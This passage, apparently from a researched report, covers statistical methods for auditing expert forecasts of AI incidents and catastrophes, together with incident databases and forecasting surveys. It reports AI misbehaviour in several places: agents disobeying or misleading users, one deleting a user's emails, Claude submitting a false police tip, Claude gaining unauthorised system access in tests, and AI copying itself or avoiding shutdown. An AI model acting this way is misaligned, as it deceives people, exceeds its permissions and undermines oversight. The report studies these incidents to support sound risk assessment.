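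If the forecast adds predictive information to the model's score but not to the cues, the expert probably weighs the cues better than the model does, and the organisation can correct the model's weights. But the test against the cues may also have been negative because there were too few failures in the data, so the auditor should compare the two tests' confidence intervals as well as their verdicts.

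### Errors in the cues

Conditioning on the cues works only as well as the cues were recorded. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In a simulated set of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. Ice cream sales falsely seemed to help predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

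A larger sample makes this error more likely, because it gives the test more power to detect the part of the confounder that the control missed. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 9% with 300 cases and 25% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger sample. The rate is usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

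In an audit, the log of near misses may have the same role as the heat ratings. Suppose the true number of near misses, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has a weight of 1, and the log has a reliability of 0.8. An expert who works with the system knows the true number. Among deployments with the same logged count, the true count still has a variance of 0.2, so the expert's forecasts predict failures that the log doesn't. The chance of a significant result is 17% with five failures, 52% with 20 and 98% with 80.

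Unlike the false positive from wrong weights, this finding is partly true, because the expert knows something that is missing from the data. However, the expert only has a more accurate count, not special insight into the deployment, and the organisation could get the same count by keeping better logs.

If the expert instead reads the same faulty log and gives it a weight of 1, the error shows up in the shared-information part. Random errors in a cue multiply its fitted weight by the cue's reliability, so the outcome model's weight is 0.8 and the expert seems to overreact. The expert does overreact when predicting from this log, but if the company fixes its logging, the expert's weight will be right and the model's will be too low.

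Some cues can't be observed directly. "Safety culture", for example, has to be scored from a questionnaire. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) consider a study of how college affects income in which the only confounder is motivation, measured with 100 questions. Researchers might control for the total score, an estimate from a statistical model of the answers, or all 100 answers separately. Perrett and Kanopka show that all three methods leave bias and produce confidence intervals with the wrong coverage, because the answers are effects of motivation, not motivation itself.

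*A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) presents tests for a treatment's effect that remain valid when continuous confounders contain random error unrelated to treatment or outcome. An auditor would have to adapt them by replacing the treatment with the expert's forecast. The tests wouldn't help if operators under-report near misses at the riskiest deployments, because that error isn't random.

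Lens model researchers have mostly corrected for a different kind of error. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, adjusted the results of 49 judgment tasks for unreliable judgments and unreliable measures of the outcome:

| Component | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (ra) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
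| Matching (G) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.73 | 0.81 |

These corrections rest partly on assumed reliabilities. Where medical studies reported none, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann used 0.73, an average from other research. They assumed 0.90 for judges in education and psychology. They did not correct for errors in the cues, and they left C out of the analysis because earlier work had found it to be small.

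The correction to G is probably too large. In a big sample, random noise in the judgments lowers Rs but not G, because G compares the predictions of two regressions and the noise ends up in the residuals. Multiplying the corrected G, Re and Rs gives 0.53, well above the corrected achievement of 0.45, although averages needn't multiply exactly. The larger reported benefit of replacing judges with their policy models, 0.23 instead of 0.07, is the models' corrected 0.62 minus the judges' uncorrected 0.39. Using the judges' corrected 0.45 would reduce the benefit to 0.17.

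### Models that fit equally well

Even with perfect measurements, models that weigh the cues differently may fit the record almost equally well. Suppose near misses and customer complaints, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.9, and the best fit gives each a weight of 0.5. Moving weight d from one cue to the other lowers the log-likelihood by about E · d² · (1 − 0.9), where E is the number of failures. With 20 failures, moving all the weight to either cue lowers it by 0.5, so the data are only 1.6 times as probable under the even split as under either extreme.

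The auditor's choice between the two single-cue models matters most when the cues diverge, as with the expert's weights on these cues earlier. If near misses are one standard deviation above average and complaints are average, the choice changes the shared-information part by 1.

The formula x′Σx allows for this kind of ambiguity because the two weights have a strongly negative covariance. It gives the two cues' contribution a standard error of 0.51 for this deployment, compared with 0.23 for one where both cues are one standard deviation above average. But it assumes that the list of cues and the form of the equation are correct. One model might add 0.05 for each near miss, and another 0.124 times the natural logarithm of one plus the number of near misses. Both add 0 when there are no near misses and 0.20 when there are four, so they would be hard to tell apart in a record of ordinary deployments.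 For 20 near misses, the first adds 1.00 and the second 0.38.

Policy models have the same problem. Brunswik thought that people let one cue stand in for another, which he called vicarious functioning. Scholten and colleagues contrast two established ways of modelling this: the regressions used in this audit and "fast-and-frugal" rules, in which a person checks cues one at a time and stops at the first that decides the answer. Both models could reproduce an expert's past answers well and still disagree about a new combination of cues. The split between the shared-information part and the remainder would then depend on which policy model is used.

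### Held-out data

Cross-validation shows how much of a model's apparent accuracy comes from chance patterns. If the cues predict outcomes with a correlation of 0.56 in the fitting data but only 0.40 in new cases, an auditor who reports the first figure as Re will overstate how predictable the outcomes are. Auditors can check the matching index G in the same way. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports cross-validated values of G from a study of how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. For one model G was −0.53, meaning its answers tended to follow the cues in the wrong direction.

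Testing the expert on held-out data doesn't remove the false positive that wrong weights cause, and can even create it. If the auditor fits the outcome model by ordinary logistic regression and tests the expert on the same cases, the score is the best weighted sum of the cues for those cases, so another weighted sum of them can't improve it. On new cases the fitted weights are no longer the best, so an expert who weights the same cues better gets a positive coefficient. The auditor should therefore estimate the weights and the expert's coefficient c together, even when the original model came from another dataset.

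The audit's result also depends on how improvement is measured. Medical researchers often use the net reclassification index, which rewards a new predictor for raising the estimated risk of people who have the event and lowering it for the others. Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, show that a predictor with no information can score well on this index, even in independent test data, if the risk models fit poorly. They also say that poor fit can't produce large improvements in the Brier score or in net benefit, a measure of a model's value for decisions. An auditor should use one of those measures instead of counting how often the expert's forecast moves the model in the right direction.

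### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls uncertain weights towards zero or a group average. This reduces the variance of the outcome model, but it brings back the false positive if the auditor tests the expert against the shrunken score. Suppose two features each have a true weight of 1, and one is present in half of deployments and the other in 5%. With 20 failures and a ridge penalty equivalent to a prior standard deviation of 1, their fitted weights would average about 0.83 and 0.49. An expert who gives the rarer feature its full weight would appear to have private information about deployments with that feature. The auditor can shrink the weights to make predictions, but should leave them unpenalised when testing for private information.

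Shrinkage is more useful for comparing experts. Errors in the fitted weights lower the matching index G, because the two fitted models' predictions agree less than the true models' would. An expert whose weights match perfectly should have a G of 1. But if the true Re is 0.05, the ceiling in the earlier rare-event example, the typical estimate with three cues would be only about 0.8 from 2,000 deployment-years and about 0.5 from 500.

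Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder found this problem in studies that asked people how likely they were to remember an item. The usual method fits separate regressions for each person. The model in their paper, *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, fits everyone together and pulls each person's weights towards the group's, by an amount that depends on how uncertain those weights are. In simulations, it recovered the true matching more accurately than the usual method. In five real datasets, it gave different values of G, mainly because of this shrinkage. The differences suggest that the usual method had understated how well people use cues. A later preprint by Leipold and colleagues, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, reports that the hierarchical model is also more accurate when the regressions omit cues or interactions.

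Similar models can improve the error bars. *A more comprehensive, more reliable multilevel approach*, a study of how accurately teachers judge their students, reports that a multilevel model gives more accurate standard errors and intervals with better coverage than separate calculations for each teacher. All these methods need several judges and assume that the judges resemble one another.

A hierarchical model pulls each expert's weights toward the group average, which can hide an unusual expert. Suppose an expert's near-miss weight is estimated at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05, while colleagues' weights average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hierarchical estimate is halfway between, at 0.175. If the starting level adjusts so that estimates for average deployments stay the same, this hardly affects a deployment with four near misses, one more than average. But for a deployment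 with 13, it moves 0.75 from the shared-information part to the remainder. If the expert does weigh near misses at 0.25, the auditor will mistake a disagreement about weights for private information.

### A joint Bayesian fit

The auditor can also fit the outcome model and the policy model together and draw many plausible sets of weights from the joint fit. Each draw gives a complete split, so the draws show how likely different splits are. In the running example, with vague priors and roughly normal errors, the shared-information part has an 87% chance of being positive and the stable remainder has a 92% chance. The shared-information part has a 74% chance of being the larger of the two.

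This approach can model errors in the cues. Perrett and Kanopka recommend fitting the measurement, treatment and outcome models together, so that the analysis adjusts for motivation itself without observing it. An audit could treat the true number of near misses in the same way. But their method estimates how unreliable the answers are from 100 questions per person, and an auditor can't do that from a single count in a log. The auditor would need a second count, for example from someone re-examining a sample of the logs.

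With few failures, the answer also depends on the prior. Suppose someone with no stake in the audit estimates this deployment's risk at 2%, with the same standard error as the model's estimate, 0.8 in log-odds. Combining the two estimates gives 1.4%, and the shared-information part falls from 0.93 to 0.58, with an interval of −0.59 to 1.75. The interval is narrower than before only because of the prior.

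### Averaging over models

When several models fit about equally well, the auditor can weight each by how well the data support it and average the resulting splits. The variance of the combined estimate is the weighted average of the variances within the models plus the variance between them. If one model estimates the shared-information part at 1.3 and another at 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.5 and equal support, the average is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.71, so using either model alone would understate the uncertainty.

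A few failures provide little evidence for weighting the models. In the example with near misses and complaints, the data favoured one model over another by only 1.6 to 1, so the averaged split would depend mostly on how plausible the auditor found each model beforehand. Averaging also leaves out any model that nobody thought of. If the models disagree strongly, reporting each model's split separately is more informative than reporting an average that matches none of them.

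### Reporting a range or no verdict

Some inputs are too uncertain for the auditor to choose a single value or even a convincing prior. King and Zeng mention companion work for cases where researchers don't know the true share of events, or know only that it lies within some interval. That method produces every result consistent with what the researchers do know. If the base rate in the running example could be anything from 0.5% to 2%, the starting level would shift by up to 0.70 in either direction, and the shared-information part would lie between 0.23 and 1.63. Uncertainty about the base rate therefore can't reverse the sign of that part, although the sampling error from five failures can.

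Before seeing the split, the auditor should decide what will count as a finding, for example that the interval excludes zero under every model on a published list. By that standard, the running example yields no finding for either part of the gap. With about 17 failures instead of five, the interval around an estimate of 0.93 for the shared-information part would just exclude zero, and about 43 failures would give an 80% chance of detecting a true value that large. A more precise estimate of the stable remainder requires only more of the expert's time, not more failures. With 160 judged cases and eight repeated answers, its standard error would fall to 0.15, and the interval around an estimate of 0.35 would clearly exclude zero.

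## AI incidents: what the counts support

Severe failures are too rare to test an expert's forecasts against, but public databases record hundreds of AI incidents a year. An auditor can fit an outcome model to those records and find out within a year or two whether a forecast was right. However, the counts depend on press coverage and record-keeping as well as on harm.

### How an event becomes an entry

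The AI Incident Database is a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone and groups all reports of one event into a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the database's definition of an incident includes near misses, while that of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm. The OECD's monitor, which finds its entries by following news media, still has far more of them. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in all of 2024 and 362 in all of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

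An event enters either record only if someone notices it, recognises that an AI system was involved and makes it public. The expected number of entries is therefore

entries = harmful events per use × amount of use × chance that an event gets recorded.

The database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. It would have risen by the same amount if use grew by 60%, the chance that a harmful event was recorded grew by 20%, and harmful events per use fell by 19%.

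The chance that an incident gets recorded changes over time. The AI Incident Database attributes its reduced intake in 2022 to limited data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. It also keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the total for a given year can depend on when the data was downloaded.

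California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, which allows a rare check on the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not significantly different from zero.

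The mismatch arises partly because the database also covers other states and cars with human supervisors. Press attention also matters. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's self-driving count rose slightly over the same period. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the news coverage.

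### A Poisson regression for yearly totals

A Poisson regression is an outcome model for counts. It adds up weighted cues to get the logarithm of the expected count, so a constant weight on the calendar year means growth by a constant percentage. One such model uses the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. Its creators saw that the counts began to climb faster around 2021, so they allowed the growth rate to change in that year. In simplified form, the model is

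ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year + d × (years since 2021),

where the last term is zero up to 2021.

The model projects a median of 1,902 recorded incidents in 2030, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500. That interval is 6 to 11 times the model's total of 215 for 2024, and about 3.5 to 7 times the 362 incidents recorded in 2025.

Its creators tested the model by forecasting each of three past years from the years before it. They compared it with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth:

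| Year | Recorded incidents | Poisson model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |

The baseline was more accurate in 2022 and 2023. The Poisson model has the smaller average error, 16 against 26, only because of 2024. It also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since nobody forecasting 2022 at the end of 2021 could have known that the growth rate had just changed.

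The Poisson model's forecasts for all three test years were too low, as was its forecast of 302 for 2025, even though it already had part of that year's data. Its 90% intervals included the actual counts for all three test years, but their width had been adjusted until they did. Even 50% intervals would include three outcomes in a row one time in eight.

The model can't forecast a decline, because its creators constrained the yearly total never to fall. If an expert expects fewer incidents next year, the gap between the expert's estimate and the model's comes partly from that assumption rather than from the record. An auditor would be wrong to treat the gap as a disagreement about how to weigh past evidence.

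### Three forecasts from one series of deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues used methods from disease surveillance, where officials also work with late and incomplete reports. They studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) between March 2017 and September 2025.

The first correction to the counts is for reporting delay. Since 2021, half of these incidents were reported within a day, and almost 98% within four months. Counts for the most recent months are still incomplete, so the correction raises them, by a factor of up to five for the latest month.

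To estimate how much of the growth came from use and attention, the study measured use by the number of developers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older bookmarks gradually losing weight. It measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake". An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12).

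These adjustments can change the conclusion. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Abraham and colleagues found that this rate was close to the long-run average after adjusting for search interest and for the tools available, measured by GitHub bookmarks. But bookmarks are a crude measure of how many deepfakes people make, and the low adjusted figure may only mean that bookmarks grew faster than use.

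For their forecasts of the next 12 months, they fitted three standard models to the delay-corrected counts. Suppose an expert simply expects the recent rate to continue, at 13 a month:

| Model | What it assumes | Incidents a month | 95% interval | Expert's 13 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Counts settle at a new, higher level | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | 48% higher |
| Prophet | The recent trend continues | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | 21% lower |
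| Gaussian process | The peak has passed | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | Five times as high |

The expert's estimate looks alarmist next to the Gaussian process forecast and slightly complacent next to Prophet's, although both models and ARIMA used the same data. The models differ more starkly on whether the year will have more than 120 incidents. If incidents vary randomly around each model's rate, the probability is about 8% under ARIMA, practically zero under the Gaussian process and practically 100% under Prophet. An expert who said 50% would be far above ARIMA and the Gaussian process but far below Prophet.

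In an audit, the choice between these models could reverse the sign of the shared-information part. Each 95% interval is calculated as if its own model were right, so the intervals give little indication of this risk. Those of Prophet and the Gaussian process don't overlap.

Abraham and colleagues also give the average of the three forecasts, 9.3 incidents a month, but recommend planning for several scenarios because the models disagree so much. The forecast period ended in September 2026. If reporting delays have not changed, reports of nearly all the incidents from that period should have appeared by the end of January 2027, and someone could then check which forecast came closest.

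### Counting misbehaviour reported on social media

Many incidents never make the news. To find them, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026, *Scheming in the wild*) searched the social network X for posts in which users shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems disobeying instructions or misleading people. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3.4 million posts. Language models filtered these and scored the strength of the evidence, which left 895 credible reports.

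Merging reports of the same event reduced the 895 reports to 698 incidents. Without this step, more attention to the same events could raise the count. One case, in which an AI agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the posts.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Growth was about 47% a month, as estimated by a Poisson regression on the daily counts. Over the same period, posts discussing this kind of behaviour grew by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3, so incidents grew much faster than either.

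Shaffer Shane and colleagues then added both measures of discussion to the regression. The estimated daily growth in the logarithm of the count fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or from about 47% a month to about 27%. Rising attention may therefore explain a good part of the growth, but the rest was statistically significant.

The remaining growth doesn't show that AI systems were behaving worse. Several new AI agents came out during those five months, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks people gave them. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots, which would raise the number of credible incidents even if the volume of discussion stayed the same. The growth rate also can't be used as a long-range forecast, because 47% a month would mean a hundredfold increase in a year.

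The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents reported on X. An expert who reads X every day may therefore give higher estimates than a model fitted to the database, and an auditor could mistake the difference for inside knowledge. Adding a count of posts to the cues would prevent that mistake.

### What insiders know

Other incidents are visible only to the company that runs the system. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely suggested that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

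The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. They had held the tip in their records since July, marked as spam, without knowing where it came from, so news monitoring could not have found it.

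Someone at Anthropic could have known about the risk of this incident or about its upcoming disclosure, which are quite different kinds of knowledge. Before July, a person familiar with the test might have noticed a gap in its rules. The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. In early October, a person who knew that the company was about to publish its report could have predicted a new entry in the databases with near certainty.

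Both are private information, and both would improve a forecast of the recorded count, but only the first would help forecast or prevent harm. An auditor can separate them by asking insiders to register, under seal, the incidents they already know about, then excluding those incidents when scoring the forecasts.

Insiders may also know how many tests or tasks a system has performed, which the public record almost never shows. But they don't know everything their systems do. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. Earlier in the year, it had to review transcripts of cybersecurity tests to discover three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A company that reviews more transcripts will find and disclose more incidents, so its count may rise because its oversight has improved.

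Legal reporting duties will close only part of this gap. The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers actual harm but not near misses, and that there is no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder would probably not have to be reported under the Act.

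### An audit that could start now

An auditor could begin in January 2027 with questions about the coming year's incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into 24 types. One question per type per quarter would give 96 questions for the year. For each question, experts would estimate the probability that the number of incidents exceeds a threshold. The auditor would set the thresholds so that about half the answers turn out to be yes.

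Whether an obvious trend will continue is a poor question to ask experts. According to MIT, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so an expert who predicts another rise adds nothing to a simple trend line. Asking whether the share will exceed the level the trend implies would be more informative.

The forecasters and the models would all use the same cue sheet, saved on the day of the forecast. For each incident type, it might list last year's count, recent growth, search interest, and a measure of use if one exists. The auditor should publish the list of cues and at least three outcome models beforehand, because the deepfake forecasts depend so much on the choice of model.

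Recent counts on the cue sheet need a delay correction. The auditor divides the number of incidents recorded so far by the share that usually appear within that time. If 80% of one type appear within three months, 20 incidents recorded by then become an estimated 25. Each type needs its own correction. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to self-driving incidents implies a median delay of 17 days, but about 12% take longer than a year. These curves all leave out incidents that nobody ever reports.

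The questions also need a fixed date for the final count, such as the end of 2028, because the database will keep adding incidents that occurred in 2027 after that date. The classification method must also stay fixed, because MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer language model, which could change incidents' types during the audit.

Questions about severity would be harder to score. When two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents, their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If ratings of the outcomes are this inconsistent, a knowledgeable expert's forecasts could easily score no better than guesses.

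The same forecasters should answer every quarter. They should also answer some questions again two weeks later, with the same cue sheet, so that the auditor can measure the noise in their estimates. The auditor could change the order of the questions and ask forecasters to note any relevant news they saw in between.

A single year of questions would probably not be enough to detect private information. In the earlier power calculation, detecting it in an expert whose stable remainders were fully justified required about 87 failures with one answer per case, or 54 with four answers per case. A question with even odds provides a quarter as much information as a rare failure, so the test would need about 350 questions with one answer each, or 220 with four. At 96 questions a year, collecting 220 would take a little over two years. Smaller categories would provide more questions, but many of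 those categories would contain no incidents.

These figures also assume that the outcomes are independent. A burst of press interest could raise the counts for most of the 24 incident types in the same quarter, and an expert who happened to be pessimistic that quarter would seem to have predicted each rise separately. Giving each quarter its own intercept in the regression solves this, because the regression then measures only how well the expert predicted which types would rise more than others.

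Nobody appears to have published an audit like this. The closest work is by Abraham and colleagues, who read the database's self-driving reports to see whether someone who knows the industry could find turning points that the statistics didn't show. They identified Waymo's first collision in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the mandatory collision data, but the researchers had already analysed that data, so the test wasn't blind. They also gave no probabilities, so nobody can split their judgment into weights, private information and noise.

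### Why mild incidents say little about severe ones

It is reasonable to watch mild incidents closely. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare them to near misses in aviation, which can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash. A mild incident shows that a particular failure is possible. Estimating how often that failure will lead to disaster requires the ratio of severe incidents to mild ones, and the record contains too few severe incidents to estimate it.

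None of the 698 incidents from X was catastrophic. By the rule of three, the share of such incidents that are catastrophic could be as high as 0.43%. At the final month's rate of 319 incidents, that limit would mean about 16 catastrophes a year. Nobody believes the true rate is that high, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the count.

Even this calculation assumes a constant ratio, and there are good reasons to expect it to change. If companies give AI agents access to payment systems or power grids, the same mistakes will do more damage. If a company encourages its staff to report every near miss, its count will rise while its risk of disaster probably falls. A mild incident can also prompt a repair that prevents a severe one.

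The available severity ratings don't help much. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 self-driving incidents using ratings that classed 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe. Yet the record includes fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. The ratings were meant to measure effects on national security, not physical injury. Extrapolating from smaller losses to larger ones is unreliable even with good data, and it would first require a consistent scale of harm.

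How serious an incident is can also depend on things that have little to do with the AI system. The false murder tip did no damage because a filter marked it as spam. If it had reached detectives, it might have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but Claude would have done the same thing and it would still count as one incident.

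## AI catastrophes: auditing forecasts without outcomes

Hundreds of experts have forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe, but no such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can fit an outcome model or test whether the experts have private information. An auditor can still check where forecasters disagree, whether each forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, and how well they have predicted other things.

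### The forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked about harms of two very different sizes.

The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The larger was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

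| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The two figures for 2100 are 1.69 apart in log-odds, so if two people accept both figures, their forecasts for that year can differ by at most that much, however strongly they disagree about the pace of progress.

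Panels can seem to contradict each other when they use different definitions. MIT's 272 experts rated 18 AI risks at 10% or more. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. LEAP's experts gave the smaller event a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by then. Yet any catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would also count as LEAP's smaller event. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the MIT survey, says its definition also included "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which may explain part of the gap. The MIT experts may also have expected several risks to materialise together, which would lower the 85% figure.

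The widest gap comes from an earlier project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians were 5.34 apart in log-odds, almost four times the gap between the expert and the model in the running example. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

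### Splitting a gap by scenario

A forecaster's total risk is a sum over scenarios:

total risk = sum of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe | scenario)

Two forecasters can therefore disagree about which scenario will happen or about how dangerous each one would be. An auditor can separate these without any outcomes, provided that both forecasters give all the numbers. Here are two invented forecasters:

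| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 60% | 20% |
| Risk if progress is rapid | 10% | 4% |
| Risk if it is not | 2% | 0.5% |
| Total risk | 6.8% | 1.2% |

The auditor combines A's scenario probabilities with B's conditional risks, which gives 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2.6%. This hybrid serves the same purpose as the policy model did when the auditor split the gap for a single deployment. Going from B's 1.2% to 2.6% changes only the scenario probabilities, so they account for 1.4 percentage points of the gap. Going from 2.6% to A's 6.8% changes only the conditional risks, which account for the other 4.2 points.

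The opposite hybrid, with B's scenario probabilities and A's conditional risks, gives 3.6%. With that one, the scenario part is 3.2 points and the conditional-risk part 2.4. Averaging the two orders removes the arbitrary choice (the result is known as the Shapley value):

| Scale | Scenario part | Conditional-risk part | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Log-odds | 0.73 | 1.06 | 1.79 |

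The order matters much less in log-odds, where the scenario part is 0.67 in one order and 0.79 in the other. In percentage points, the auditor can also split the conditional-risk part by scenario. A's and B's estimates of the risk under rapid progress differ by 6 points, and multiplying this by the average probability of rapid progress, 0.4, gives 2.4 points. The same calculation for the other scenario gives 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points. A and B would therefore do well to start by discussing what happens after rapid progress.

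A and B should know by the end of 2030 whether AI progress was rapid. If it was, A will put the risk at 10% and B at 4%, a gap of 0.98 in log-odds. If it wasn't, they will put it at 2% and 0.5%, a gap of 1.40. Either result will remove some of their disagreement, but neither will show whose estimate of the risk at that pace was right.

Both sides in the group of 22 expected powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, the medians imply a conditional risk of about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics. Almost all of the gap between their catastrophe forecasts would then come from the difference in conditional risk.

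A different choice of scenario changes that result. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Suppose, for illustration, that the concerned group gave displacement by 2100 an 80% chance and the skeptics 10%, with risks of catastrophe given displacement of 25% and 1.2%. The total risks are still 20% and 0.12%, but the scenario probabilities now account for 2.2 of the 5.3 log-odds gap between the groups. The auditor should fix the list of scenarios before seeing the forecasts, for the same reason that the list of cues should be fixed in advance.

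Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

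Such questions also test whether a participant's forecasts are consistent. In one of the project's illustrations, a concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant would change the forecast to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't. These answers are consistent because their weighted average equals the original forecast (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). A weighted average of 15%, for example, would have contradicted that forecast.

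When forecasters give arguments but no numbers, an auditor can sort the arguments by type. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies disputes about AI as causal, predictive, evaluative or definitional. It finds that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and an opponent disagreed mainly about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. Debates about AI companions were more about values and definitions, such as whether an artificial relationship can count as human connection. Later evidence could settle a causal dispute but not a definitional one.

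### Why panel medians may not add up

The scenario formula holds for one forecaster's probabilities, but not for a panel's medians. Suppose three forecasters give rapid progress a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They put the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress at 30%, 10% and 1% respectively, and see no risk otherwise. Their total risk estimates are 3%, 5% and 0.9%, with a median of 3%. Multiplying the median scenario probability by the median conditional risk gives 5%. The two results differ because forecasters who consider rapid progress more likely also consider it less dangerous.

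An auditor should do the calculation on each respondent's answers before taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. It divided each respondent's AI risk by that respondent's total risk, and the median expert's ratio was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

A further problem is that LEAP's scenario question asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, rather than asking for the probability of each scenario. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the first version of the LEAP report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, showed why a predicted share of panelists is different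 from a probability.

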